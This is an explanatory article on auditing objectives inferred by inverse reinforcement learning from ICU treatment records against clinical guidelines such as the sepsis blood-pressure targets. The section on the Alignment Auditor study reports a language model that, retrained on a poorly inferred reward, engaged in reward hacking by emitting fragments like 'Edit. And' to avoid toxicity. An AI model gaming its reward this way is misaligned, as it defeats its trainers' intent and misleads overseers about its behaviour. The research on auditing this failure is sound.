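# Checking AI-inferred values against professional guidelines of uneven quality

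## Learned objectives, professional guidelines and what a comparison can test

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses records of what people do to infer what they are trying to achieve. In medicine, researchers have used it to estimate what intensive-care doctors aim for when they treat sepsis, adjust a ventilator or raise a patient's blood pressure. The inferred goal of a person or system is called a learned objective, and it is usually a mathematical function. Nobody can look up the true objective, so auditors often compare the learned one with published professional guidelines. The value of this comparison is uncertain because many guidelines rest on weak evidence, later research overturns some of their advice, and practitioners only partly follow them.

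When treating dangerously low blood pressure, or hypotension, intensive-care staff monitor the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. They raise it with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Suppose IRL software infers from thousands of treatment records that the doctors value a MAP above about 65 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), much as *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found in records of 9,404 intensive-care stays. An auditor then finds the same number in the international guideline on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that often causes hypotension. What can the auditor conclude from the match?

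### How software infers an objective

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a series of decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019) applies it to medicine. The state is the patient's condition, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, and the action is the treatment. The patient's biology determines the next state.

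A policy is a rule that says which action the decision-maker takes in each situation; "give a vasopressor whenever MAP is below 65" is a policy. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from reward to policy. The programmer writes down a reward function r, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected total

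E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. IRL goes the other way. It starts from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and looks for a reward function under which those actions would have been good choices.

In an invented example of this inference, a patient's blood pressure each hour is low, middling or high. A drug raises it by one level, and without the drug it stays the same. The records show that the doctor gives the drug whenever the pressure is low and withholds it whenever the pressure is middling. If the doctor thinks one hour ahead, giving the drug implies a preference for middling over low, and withholding it implies a preference for middling over high. A reward function of 0 for low, 10 for middling and 4 for high would produce this behaviour.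 So would 0, 10 and −50, which ranks high pressure below low. The doctor never has to choose between low and high, so the records don't show which the doctor considers worse.

Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes inferring a reward function from behaviour as an "ill-posed problem" for that reason. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also assumes that the behaviour roughly pursues the objective. If a doctor withheld a drug because the pharmacy had run out, IRL would still count the decision as a preference. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024), which applies IRL to hypotension and sepsis, warns that poor decisions in the data can lead to an incorrect reward function.

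Researchers accept these difficulties because learning doctors' goals is more useful than copying their actions. Software that only copies doctors learns to give vasopressors when blood pressure is low, but not that the goal is to keep the pressure above 65. Chang and colleagues argue that this goal is what would carry over to a hospital with different treatments. Researchers often score a learned policy by action matching, the share of cases in which it picks the action that the practitioner took. A good score shows little beyond successful imitation, since all three reward functions in the invented example would score 100 percent.

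### Why auditors turn to guidelines

In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward function, generates behaviour from it and checks whether IRL recovers that function. Researchers can't do this with hospital data. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) point out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* that medical records usually contain no explicit information about the reward function.

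An auditor could ask experts instead, though this would take some of their time. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* used 123 variables about each patient's condition and treatment, and drew on several rounds of clinicians' comments. Experts also disagree with each other. For *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026) approached 25 of the 40 critical-care consultants at a hospital in Edinburgh and interviewed 18 of them for ten minutes each. Twelve used 65 mmHg as their standard target, and the other six used something else.

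The remaining option is to see whether patients do better when doctors pursue the objective. Randomised trials can show this, but they take years and may need thousands of patients. Existing records are quicker to consult but much harder to interpret, because the sickest patients get the most aggressive treatment and also die most often, a problem called confounding. Nielsen, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *38th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, examined 5,922 admissions of patients on vasopressors at a Boston hospital. Only 167 of these patients consistently kept a MAP above 65, and they had lower mortality. The higher pressure may have protected them, or they may have been less ill to begin with and their pressure easier to maintain. In the trials that assigned pressure targets at random, aiming higher did not improve survival, which favours the second explanation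 for at least part of the difference.

Guidelines are easy to consult and often give a number, so auditors use them as a reference standard, which means they treat the guideline as correct for the purpose of checking results against it. Treating it as correct is the auditor's choice and doesn't strengthen the evidence behind it.

### What a guideline contains and how panels grade it

A guideline is a document in which a professional body sets out how its members should act. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined the clinical kind in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", and required a systematic review of the evidence behind them. The sepsis guideline in the blood-pressure case comes from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a joint project of the Society of Critical Care Medicine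 (SCCM) and its European counterpart. A panel of 69 people from 23 countries wrote the current edition (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, 2026). Each recommendation needed the agreement of at least 80 percent of the eligible panelists who voted.

The edition has 129 separate statements, so "the objective agrees with the guideline" is too imprecise a finding. A match is agreement between one element of a learned objective and one recommendation. An objective for treating hypotension might reward both higher blood pressure and lungs free of fluid, and each needs its own comparison. Whether an element matches also depends on the recommendation's wording. According to Prescott and colleagues, the 2021 panel recommended a MAP of 65 or higher, which makes 65 a floor. The 2026 panel recommends an initial target of 65 "over higher MAP targets". A reward function that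 keeps increasing as MAP rises from 65 to 80 fits the older wording but conflicts with the newer one.

Guideline panels usually give a recommendation two grades: certainty of evidence, which is how well studies support the recommendation, and strength of recommendation, which is how firmly the panel tells practitioners to act.

Cardiologists in Europe and America give each recommendation a class for its strength and a letter for its level of evidence. Class I means that doctors should use the treatment, Class IIa that it is reasonable, Class IIb that they may consider it, and Class III that they should avoid it because it does not help or does harm. In *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) describe Level A as several randomised trials or one large one, Level B as a single randomised trial or observational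 studies, and Level C as expert opinion, which was the basis of 46 percent of the recommendations they counted. Any class can go with any level. The American grading table, which appears in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, includes a warning that Level C does not make a recommendation weak.

The sepsis panel, like many others, uses GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *Patient Education and Self‐Management in Adults With Temporomandibular Disorders*, a review that applies GRADE to jaw disorders, defines high certainty as the reviewers being very confident that the true effect lies close to their estimate, and very low certainty as the true effect being likely to differ substantially from it.

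GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation as either strong ("we recommend") or conditional ("we suggest"). A strong recommendation applies to all or most patients in the situation, while a conditional one is a course that most would want but a substantial proportion would not. The selection below, from SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), shows how freely the two grades combine.

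| Recommendation for adults with sepsis or septic shock | Strength | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use starch solutions for resuscitation | Strong | High |
| In septic shock, aim at first for a MAP of 65 rather than higher | Strong | Moderate |
| In possible, probable or definite septic shock, give antimicrobials immediately, ideally within an hour | Strong | Very low |
| Prefer balanced salt solutions to ordinary saline | Conditional | Moderate |
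| In septic shock at age 65 or over, aim at first for a MAP of 60–65 rather than higher | Conditional | Low |

A panel can have good reasons for making a strong recommendation on poor evidence. A Brazilian anaesthesiology guideline, *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, lists clear benefit, minimal risk, low cost and the lack of a safe alternative as such reasons. The word "recommend" is therefore a bad guide for an auditor judging whether the advice is true. Prescott and colleagues caution that conditional recommendations are less suitable for rigid performance metrics, since good doctors will depart from them for some patients. A learned objective that departs from one may likewise reflect sensible tailoring to patients.

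Some of the sepsis panel's statements carry no grade. Under the label "in our practice", the panel reports what its own members do where evidence is limited. For instance, 86.6 percent of them at least sometimes give vasopressors through an ordinary vein instead of a central line. Prescott and colleagues state that these reports are not guidance. An auditor who matched a learned objective to one of them would be comparing one group's practice with another's.

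### Three questions a match might answer

An auditor who finds 65 in both the learned objective and the guideline might want to know whether the method correctly inferred what the doctors aim for, whether the profession endorses that aim, or whether the aim is good for patients.

Endorsement is the easiest to establish because the comparison tests it directly. The auditor only has to read the right edition of the guideline and the recommendation that applies to the patients in question.

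A match between the inferred values and a guideline is evidence that the method recovered doctors' objectives only if doctors pursue what the guideline recommends. Adherence is the share of applicable cases in which practitioners follow a recommendation. If adherence is high, a match gives some support to the method. But a method that accurately captured practice should disagree with the guideline when adherence is low, so a match would then be a reason for suspicion.

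Benefit to patients depends on whether the recommendation is right. Some recommendations end in reversal, which happens when later evidence or a later guideline overturns an established practice or recommendation. A learned objective can also match a guideline because of a shared error, a mistake that appears in both because one influenced the other or both had the same source. If a panel chose a wrong number, doctors learned it from the guideline, and the software then extracted it from their records, the auditor would find that the objective and the guideline agreed perfectly even though both were wrong.

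The three answers differ for older patients on vasopressors. *The evolution of mean arterial pressure in critically ill patients on vasopressors* (Masse, Adhikari and colleagues, 2022) uses hourly readings from 429 patients aged 65 or over in Canadian intensive-care units. Their MAP averaged about 72.5 while they were on the drugs. Software that learned from those readings could plausibly infer that staff value a pressure in the low 70s.

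The profession's answer in 2021 was 65 or higher, so this objective would have passed an audit against that edition. Against the 2026 recommendation of 60–65 for the same age group it would fail, with no change in the doctors or the software. (Sepsis was the reason for admission in only 200 of the 429 cases, so the sepsis guideline would not cover all of them.)

For patients, the evidence leans towards the lower range. In the 65 Trial, which Prescott and colleagues summarise, doctors aimed for 60–65 in one group and chose their own targets in the other, where MAP averaged 73, close to the Canadian figure. Of the 2,463 patients in the analysis, 41.0 percent died within 90 days in the first group and 43.8 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. When the panel pooled trials in this age group, lower targets reduced the risk of death by 11 percent, with a 95 percent confidence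 interval from 2 to 19 percent. The gap was much larger in a later trial, OPTPRESS, where 39.3 percent of patients died with a target of 80–85, against 28.6 percent with 65–70. The review *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine* advises caution about the size of that difference because the investigators stopped the trial early. OPTPRESS also tested pressures well above the low 70s, so it has little bearing on whether 62 is better than 72. The panel rated the certainty for its new recommendation as low.

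Even what doctors are aiming for is less certain than it looks. In the Canadian study, the MAP targets in written orders averaged about 65, some seven points below what patients had. MacKay and colleagues found a wider gap in Edinburgh, where 34 of 42 patients on vasopressors had a starting target of 65 and the group's MAP averaged 77.6. Staff may want an unwritten safety margin, they may be slow to turn down a drug that is working, or the pressure may rise as patients recover. Each explanation implies a different objective, and the blood-pressure readings alone fit all of them.

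## Theory and controlled tests of what behaviour reveals

Some of the uncertainty in inverse reinforcement learning comes from having too few records, and collecting more removes it. The rest would remain even if an analyst knew exactly what a doctor would do in every possible situation, so more blood-pressure readings would not have settled what the Canadian staff were aiming for. Theorists have worked out how large this remaining uncertainty is, and experimenters have tested inference methods on artificial cases where they knew the objective beforehand.

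### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

The extreme case is a reward function that assigns zero to every situation and action. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the one doctors follow. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field, points out that the zero function is always a possible solution. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. That excludes the zero function, but doctors' true objective may not be the one with the widest margin.

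Many less obvious candidates remain. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, known as a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to the next state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this addition, called reward shaping, never changes which policy is best. The reason is that the additions cancel. Over a whole course of treatment they sum to

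[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

which depends only on the patient's starting state. Every plan that begins there gains or loses the same amount.

The result can look very misleading. The invented doctor's rewards are again 0, 10 and 4 for an hour that ends in low, middling or high pressure. Suppose γ is 0.5, high pressure stays high whatever the doctor does, and the potential is 0 for low and middling pressure and −20 for high.

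| Change over one hour | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stays low (no drug) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low to middling (drug) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Middling stays middling (no drug) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Middling to high (drug) | 4 | −10 | −6 |
| High stays high | 4 | +10 | 14 |

From middling pressure, withholding the drug for good earns 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 under both reward functions. Giving it earns 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 under the original and −6 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 8 under the new one, so the doctor should act the same way under both. But an auditor who read the new entries would see 14 points an hour for staying at high pressure and 10 for staying at middling pressure, and might report a conflict with a guideline that recommends middling pressure. A different potential could just as easily make a conflict look like a match.

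Comparing a reward function with a recommendation entry by entry is unsafe. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about two reward functions, which can be close number by number but very dissimilar, or far apart but equivalent. They propose distance measures that put an upper limit on how much worse a person could do by pursuing one function when the other is correct. An auditor can follow the same principle by checking which treatment the learned objective favours in the situation a recommendation describes.

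### When the ambiguity matters

The invented doctor's records fit a value of −50 for high pressure as well as they fit 4, but replacing 4 with −50 is not shaping. Shaping preserves the best policy in any environment, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) confirms that no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to do so, even for someone with certain kinds of partial knowledge of the environment. The records fit both values only because of how the hospital's drug works. Suppose the hospital switched to a drug that raises pressure by two levels at once. A patient with low pressure could then only stay low or go to high, and the doctor should treat if high pressure is worth 4 but not if it is worth −50.

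Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity does no harm when people use the learned reward in the environment where the software learned it, but that the reward isn't guaranteed to transfer to a new environment. A hospital that wants software to act as its own doctors do on its own wards can therefore largely ignore the ambiguity, but an auditor comparing the reward with a guideline can't, because guideline panels write for hospitals with different drugs, equipment and patients.

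Inconsistent decisions help to reduce the ambiguity. Many methods assume that people usually choose the better action and make more errors when little is at stake. The usual formula, Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of action a in state s as

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For the invented doctor, treating low pressure at once is worth 20 points and waiting an hour is worth 10. With β at 0.3, the doctor would treat in 95 percent of such hours. If only 2 points separated the options, the figure would be 65 percent. The frequency of slips thus carries information about how much the doctor cares, which perfect behaviour would hide.

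Under this formula, a complete record determines the reward function up to shaping and changes that keep each action's average immediate reward the same. Those averages also depend on the environment. If a drug works nine times in ten, a rule that gives 10 points for success and 0 for failure averages 9 points per dose. A rule that gives 9 points for every dose, regardless of the result, has the same average. In a hospital where the drug works half the time, the first rule averages 5 and the second still averages 9.

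Observing people in more than one setting can narrow the choice further. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows, for a closely related model of noisy behaviour, that demonstrations of the same objective in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. Hospitals with different drugs might supply the environments, provided that their doctors want the same thing and make errors that follow the assumed formula.

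### Separating goals from mistakes

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a person's behaviour reveals when the analyst doesn't know which mistakes that person makes. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusions. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

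Any reward function at all is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The Canadian staff may be aiming for 65 and missing, or aiming for the low 70s and succeeding. Armstrong and Mindermann also construct absurd explanations that fit just as well:

- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed actions regardless.
- The person gets a point for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner takes the most rewarding action available.
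- The person loses a point for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner always takes the least rewarding action.

Under the last of these explanations, a doctor who raises a patient's blood pressure hates doing so and reliably does what they hate. Watching the doctor in more hospitals would not refute this explanation, because it would fit anything the doctor did there.

Scientists usually reject such theories because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given explanation. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function must yield the policy, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the policy's own program. The absurd explanations come close to this minimum because each adds only a few instructions to that program. A realistic explanation needs more information, such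 as when and how strongly an irrelevant number influences a person's judgement. Preferring simplicity would therefore favour the absurd explanations. It also can't distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite, since reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

A short proof shows that the absurd explanations exist, but the claim that they are simple depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are much longer. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple theory of human error. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it alone means that simplicity can't identify what doctors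 value.

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like, which people could not have derived from observation alone. Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but her reasoning differs. Interviews with doctors provide such evidence if the interviewer can assume that the answers mean what they appear to mean.

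### A guideline as the missing assumption

A guideline could supply the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires, though they do not discuss guidelines. An analyst could assume that doctors are trying to reach the recommended pressure and count departures from it as errors. A milder approach is to give reward functions that peak near 65 a higher prior probability. An analyst could also give the software a variable that records only whether pressure is above or below 65, so the software cannot find any other threshold.

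The assumption may well be sensible, but it makes a later comparison with the same guideline circular. Bayes' rule shows why:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the data under explanation A / probability of the data under explanation B).

Suppose hypothesis A is that the staff want 65 and are slow to turn the drug down, and hypothesis B is that they want 72 and get it. If both predict the same readings, the ratio in brackets is 1. An analyst who starts with odds of nine to one in favour of A, because of the guideline, will still have those odds however many patients are observed. The learned objective will probably match the guideline, but the match will reflect only the analyst's initial assumption.

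Circularity can also enter in ways that are harder to see. A researcher may fit several reward functions without consulting any guideline, then discard those that look clinically implausible and publish the one that remains. Clinicians who comment on a model during its development know the guideline, so their comments will tend to push the model towards it.

An auditor can still test the parts of the objective that the guideline did not shape. If the analyst used the blood-pressure recommendation to choose among reward functions, a recommendation about fluids might check a different part. The analyst could also choose the reward function using interviews or written orders and reserve the guideline for the test. This separation is only partial, because doctors may have learned their answers from the guideline, but the software does not receive the expected result as an input.

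### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Inferring people's goals from their behaviour requires an assumption about how they turn goals into actions, and if that assumption is false, the inferred goals will be wrong. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour are well known to be misspecified in most applications, meaning that they get this assumption wrong. No model will be perfect, so the practical concern is how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred goals.

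Skalse and Abate write g for the real process that turns the true reward R* into behaviour, and f for the analyst's model of that process. The analyst infers a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*), and the model is robust if every such R_H is close to R*. They prove that the standard models tolerate some kinds of error. But even a mild error in the discount factor γ, or in the analyst's beliefs about the effects of actions, can make the inferred reward very wrong.

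Suppose a treatment does 19 points of harm once, and each later hour of better health is worth b points before discounting. With an hourly discount factor of γ, those hours are worth γb + γ²b + … = γb / (1 − γ) in total. If doctors treat half of such patients, an analyst may conclude that the harm and the benefit balance. With γ at 0.95, the benefit is 19b, so b is 1. With γ at 0.99, it is 99b, so b is about 0.19. Raising γ by 0.04 therefore cuts the inferred value of an hour of better health to about a fifth, and nobody knows doctors' discount factor that precisely. Much of the behavioural research that Skalse and Abate cite suggests that people may not even have a constant one.

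Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They identify conditions under which small errors in the model of behaviour cause only small errors in the reward. They saw this pattern in simulated grid worlds, in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, and with demonstrations by real people. Skalse and Abate object that this work compares rewards number by number and assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real cases lack. They add that many of its results need a mathematical condition that may not hold in typical cases.

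The findings are compatible, since Skalse and Abate prove how large errors can become and Hong and colleagues measured how large they were in a few small tasks. Errors in clinical work are probably closer to the large ones that Skalse and Abate show are possible. An analyst of hospital records has to estimate how patients respond to treatment and how far ahead doctors plan, and Skalse and Abate found the greatest sensitivity to these two estimates.

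### The Alignment Auditor

Researchers can measure such errors directly when they set the objective themselves. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this with language models, using an existing toxicity classifier, a program that scores how offensive a text is. They defined the true reward as the negative of the classifier's score, then used reinforcement learning to train several models to earn it, with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. Before training, between about 12 and 26 percent of the models' continuations of high-risk prompts were toxic. Afterwards, the figure was 2 percent or below for most models. The trained model stands in for the doctor, and the audit must infer its objective from its text.

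In the first step of the audit, the trained and untrained models each continue every prompt for about 20 tokens (word fragments). The method treats the trained model's text, o⁺, as preferred to the untrained model's, o⁻.

The reward function to infer has the form R(o) = θ·φ(o). Here φ(o) is a list of numbers that represents the text inside the language model, and θ is a list of unknown weights. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of choices between two options, links the rewards to the preferences:

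P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)])).

With α set to 1, equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent and a gap of 2 points gives 88 percent. The audit uses this formula to model behaviour.

Bou and colleagues then apply Bayesian IRL, which produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They start with a bell curve centred on zero for each weight and update it with the pairs. A wide final distribution means many reward functions still fit. They divide the data into five rounds, and the distribution from each round is the starting point for the next. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

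| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the inferred reward favours the trained model's text | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Chance that it ranks a non-toxic text above a toxic one | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant (lower means a narrower distribution) | −196 | −897 |

These numbers support a weaker claim than Bou and colleagues' conclusion that the sequential rounds effectively eliminate non-identifiability. The log-determinant adds up the narrowing across all the weights, and Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each has its own weight, the drop from −196 to −897 means the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16 percent. The distribution would also narrow regardless of what the data contained. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a new pair can't make the weights less precise, even if it contradicts all the earlier pairs. A correctly fitted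 distribution of this type therefore never widens, although Bou and colleagues expect widening to reveal conflicting data or a wrong model.

Their check for shortcuts is more informative. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether the audit could identify the affected outputs. The uncertainty of the inferred reward identified them well, scoring 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average inferred reward scored about 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier below 0.6. Uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the mathematics, because in a linear model unusual inputs automatically have more uncertain rewards. The audit can therefore flag unfamiliar texts, but the inferred reward for a familiar text can still be wrong.

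Bou and colleagues then retrained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from round two or later, toxicity fell about as much as when they trained on the classifier itself. The reward from round one led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers intended. The retrained model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". The one-round and five-round rewards predicted preferences almost equally well, so this failure could not have been detected from predictive accuracy alone. Action matching has the same weakness.

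The method did slightly better with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the inferred reward favoured the trained model's text in 77.3 percent of pairs. When the true objective was a helpfulness score, the figures were 72.5 percent for the smaller model and 72.9 percent for the larger.

In *Learning from Failures*, much the same team (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tried another way to reduce the ambiguity. They give extra weight to pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and require a wider gap between the two texts' scores in those pairs. They prove that these requirements leave a smaller set of possible reward functions. Any added requirement can do that, even a mistaken one, so it matters whether the remaining functions resemble the true one, and Patel and colleagues report that they do. One version of their method uses known toxicity labels to find the errors.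 An auditor who used a guideline in place of those labels would be correcting the learned objective wherever it disagreed with the guideline, and so could learn nothing from their later agreement.

### Replacing the classifier with a guideline

The classifier could score any text, so Bou and colleagues could check the inferred reward on whatever text they chose. A guideline covers far fewer cases. The 129 statements in the sepsis guideline do not assign a number to every combination of blood pressure, kidney function and fluid in the lungs, and they rarely indicate how much of one benefit a doctor should give up for another. An auditor can compare the learned reward function with a few recommendations, but most of it will have no counterpart in the guideline.

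Bou and colleagues also knew that, apart from the penalty for drifting, their model had learned to pursue the classifier's score, because they had trained it to. Nobody trains doctors to maximise adherence to a guideline, so a mismatch between the inferred values and the guideline need not mean that the method failed.

A faulty reference standard also does more harm in a hospital. Toxicity classifiers make mistakes, but these did not undermine the experiment because it tested whether the method could recover the classifier's scores, right or wrong. An auditor checking whether an objective is good for patients, however, could be misled by errors in the standard. The retraining step is also hard to reproduce in a hospital. It would require treating patients according to the learned objective and comparing their outcomes with those of patients treated according to the true objective, which nobody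 has. A simulated hospital would avoid the danger to patients, but its builders would have to estimate patients' responses from the same kind of records.

Without these checks, a narrow distribution can give false confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of human rewards can lead to confident but disastrous decisions. Suppose an analyst applied Bayesian IRL to the Canadian readings, assuming that staff achieve the pressure they want, apart from random error. If the 429 patients' averages had a standard deviation of 8 around the mean of 72.5, the analyst would be 95 percent sure that the staff wanted a pressure between 71.7 and 73.3. If the staff wanted the pressure in their written orders, about 65, the interval would miss the true value by more than six points. Readings from another ten thousand patients would narrow the interval without moving it closer to that value.

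## How much a match with a fallible rule should raise confidence

An auditor can use a guideline to catch a confident mistake of this kind only if the guideline is right where the learned objective is wrong. How much a match should raise confidence therefore depends on how often the guideline is right and on whether the guideline and the objective tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two answers and independent errors

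The simplest recommendations answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether more of a fluid is better or worse for a certain kind of patient. A learned objective also implies an answer, because its reward either rises or falls with the amount of fluid. Let p be the probability that the objective's answer is right about what is good for patients, judged before anyone reads the guideline, and let q be the probability that the recommendation is right about this.

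Assume for now that the two err independently. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines independent sources as ones whose reports each depend only on the fact they report, and not on what the other sources report. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.6, then 100 such questions divide up like this on average:

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned element right | 42 | 28 |
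| Learned element wrong | 18 | 12 |

Each question has only two possible answers, so the objective and the guideline agree whenever both are wrong. They therefore match on 54 questions, 42 that both get right and 12 that both get wrong, which makes the objective right on 78 percent of the matches. They conflict on the other 46, and the objective is right on 28 of those, or 61 percent.

In general,

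P(right | match) = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Dividing this by the probability of being wrong gives the odds:

odds after a match = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

A match multiplies the odds that the element is right by q/(1 − q), and a mismatch divides them by the same factor. The next table keeps p at 0.7, and its inputs are illustrative rather than measured.

| q | Factor | Confidence after a match | Confidence after a mismatch |
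|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

An auditor learns nothing from checking a learned objective against a recommendation that is right half the time. If the recommendation is right 95 percent of the time, the check can nearly settle whether the objective is right, and a conflict changes the auditor's confidence more than a match does. If it is right 60 percent of the time, an auditor who finds a conflict should still think the objective is more likely right than wrong.

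The French mathematician Augustin Cournot gave the same formula in the 1840s for two witnesses who agree. The *English Translation of Cournot's "Exposition de la théorie des chances"* (2019) also contains a warning that if neither witness's reliability is known, the rate at which they agree gives only a relation between the two reliabilities, not the value of either. For example, a match rate of 54 percent fits a method that is right 70 percent of the time and a guideline that is right 60 percent of the time, but it fits 90 and 55 percent equally well.

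An auditor who only wants to know whether the software recovered the doctors' aims can also use the formula, with q as the probability that doctors pursue what the recommendation advises.

### When the objective copies the guideline

A match is weaker evidence when the inferred value and the guideline can share an error, because they are then not independent. Doctors learn guidelines during training, and some use order forms with the recommended number already filled in, so the software may simply be recovering the guideline's number from their records. High adherence can be a sign of copying, although doctors may also follow a recommendation because they would have done the same without it.

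To add copying to the calculation, suppose that with probability c the learned element copies the guideline. Otherwise it is independent of the guideline and right with probability p, as before. A copied element always matches, and it is right whenever the guideline is. Hence

P(match and right) = q[c + (1 − c)p],

P(match and wrong) = (1 − q)[c + (1 − c)(1 − p)],

and the odds after a match are

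q/(1 − q) × [c + (1 − c)p] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

The first factor is the guideline's own odds of being right. The second is the learned objective's contribution, which is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, when p is 0.7 and there is no copying. If c is 0.5 instead, the contribution falls to 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, and it approaches 1 as copying becomes certain.

Copying also changes the confidence that the auditor should have before the comparison, which becomes cq + (1 − c)p. With c at 0.5 and p at 0.7, the results are:

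| q | Before the comparison | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.11 |

A match with the weaker guideline adds almost no confidence, while a match with the stronger one raises it considerably, but only to 0.96, and the auditor could have reached 0.95 by reading the guideline and ignoring the software. Mismatches have the same effect as before because a copied element cannot differ from the guideline, so an audit affected by copying can still find faults even when it can't confirm much.

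Practice can also shape the guideline, for example when a panel has little evidence and writes down what its members already do. If the panel copies practice half the time and the software captures that practice, a match raises confidence only from p = 0.70 to 0.73 when q = 0.6.

Doctors and panels can make the same mistake without copying each other, because both may have read the same misleading trial. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence has a 0.8 probability of not being misleading, even a million jurors can't raise the probability of a correct verdict much above 0.8. The same limit applies to thousands of treatment decisions by doctors who trust one trial.

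In a milder version of the problem, some kinds of case are harder than others for everyone. Cournot calculated that two judges whose rate of agreement implies that each is right 90 percent of the time may then be right as little as 81 percent of the time. That limit assumes that the judges are right at least half the time on every kind of case.

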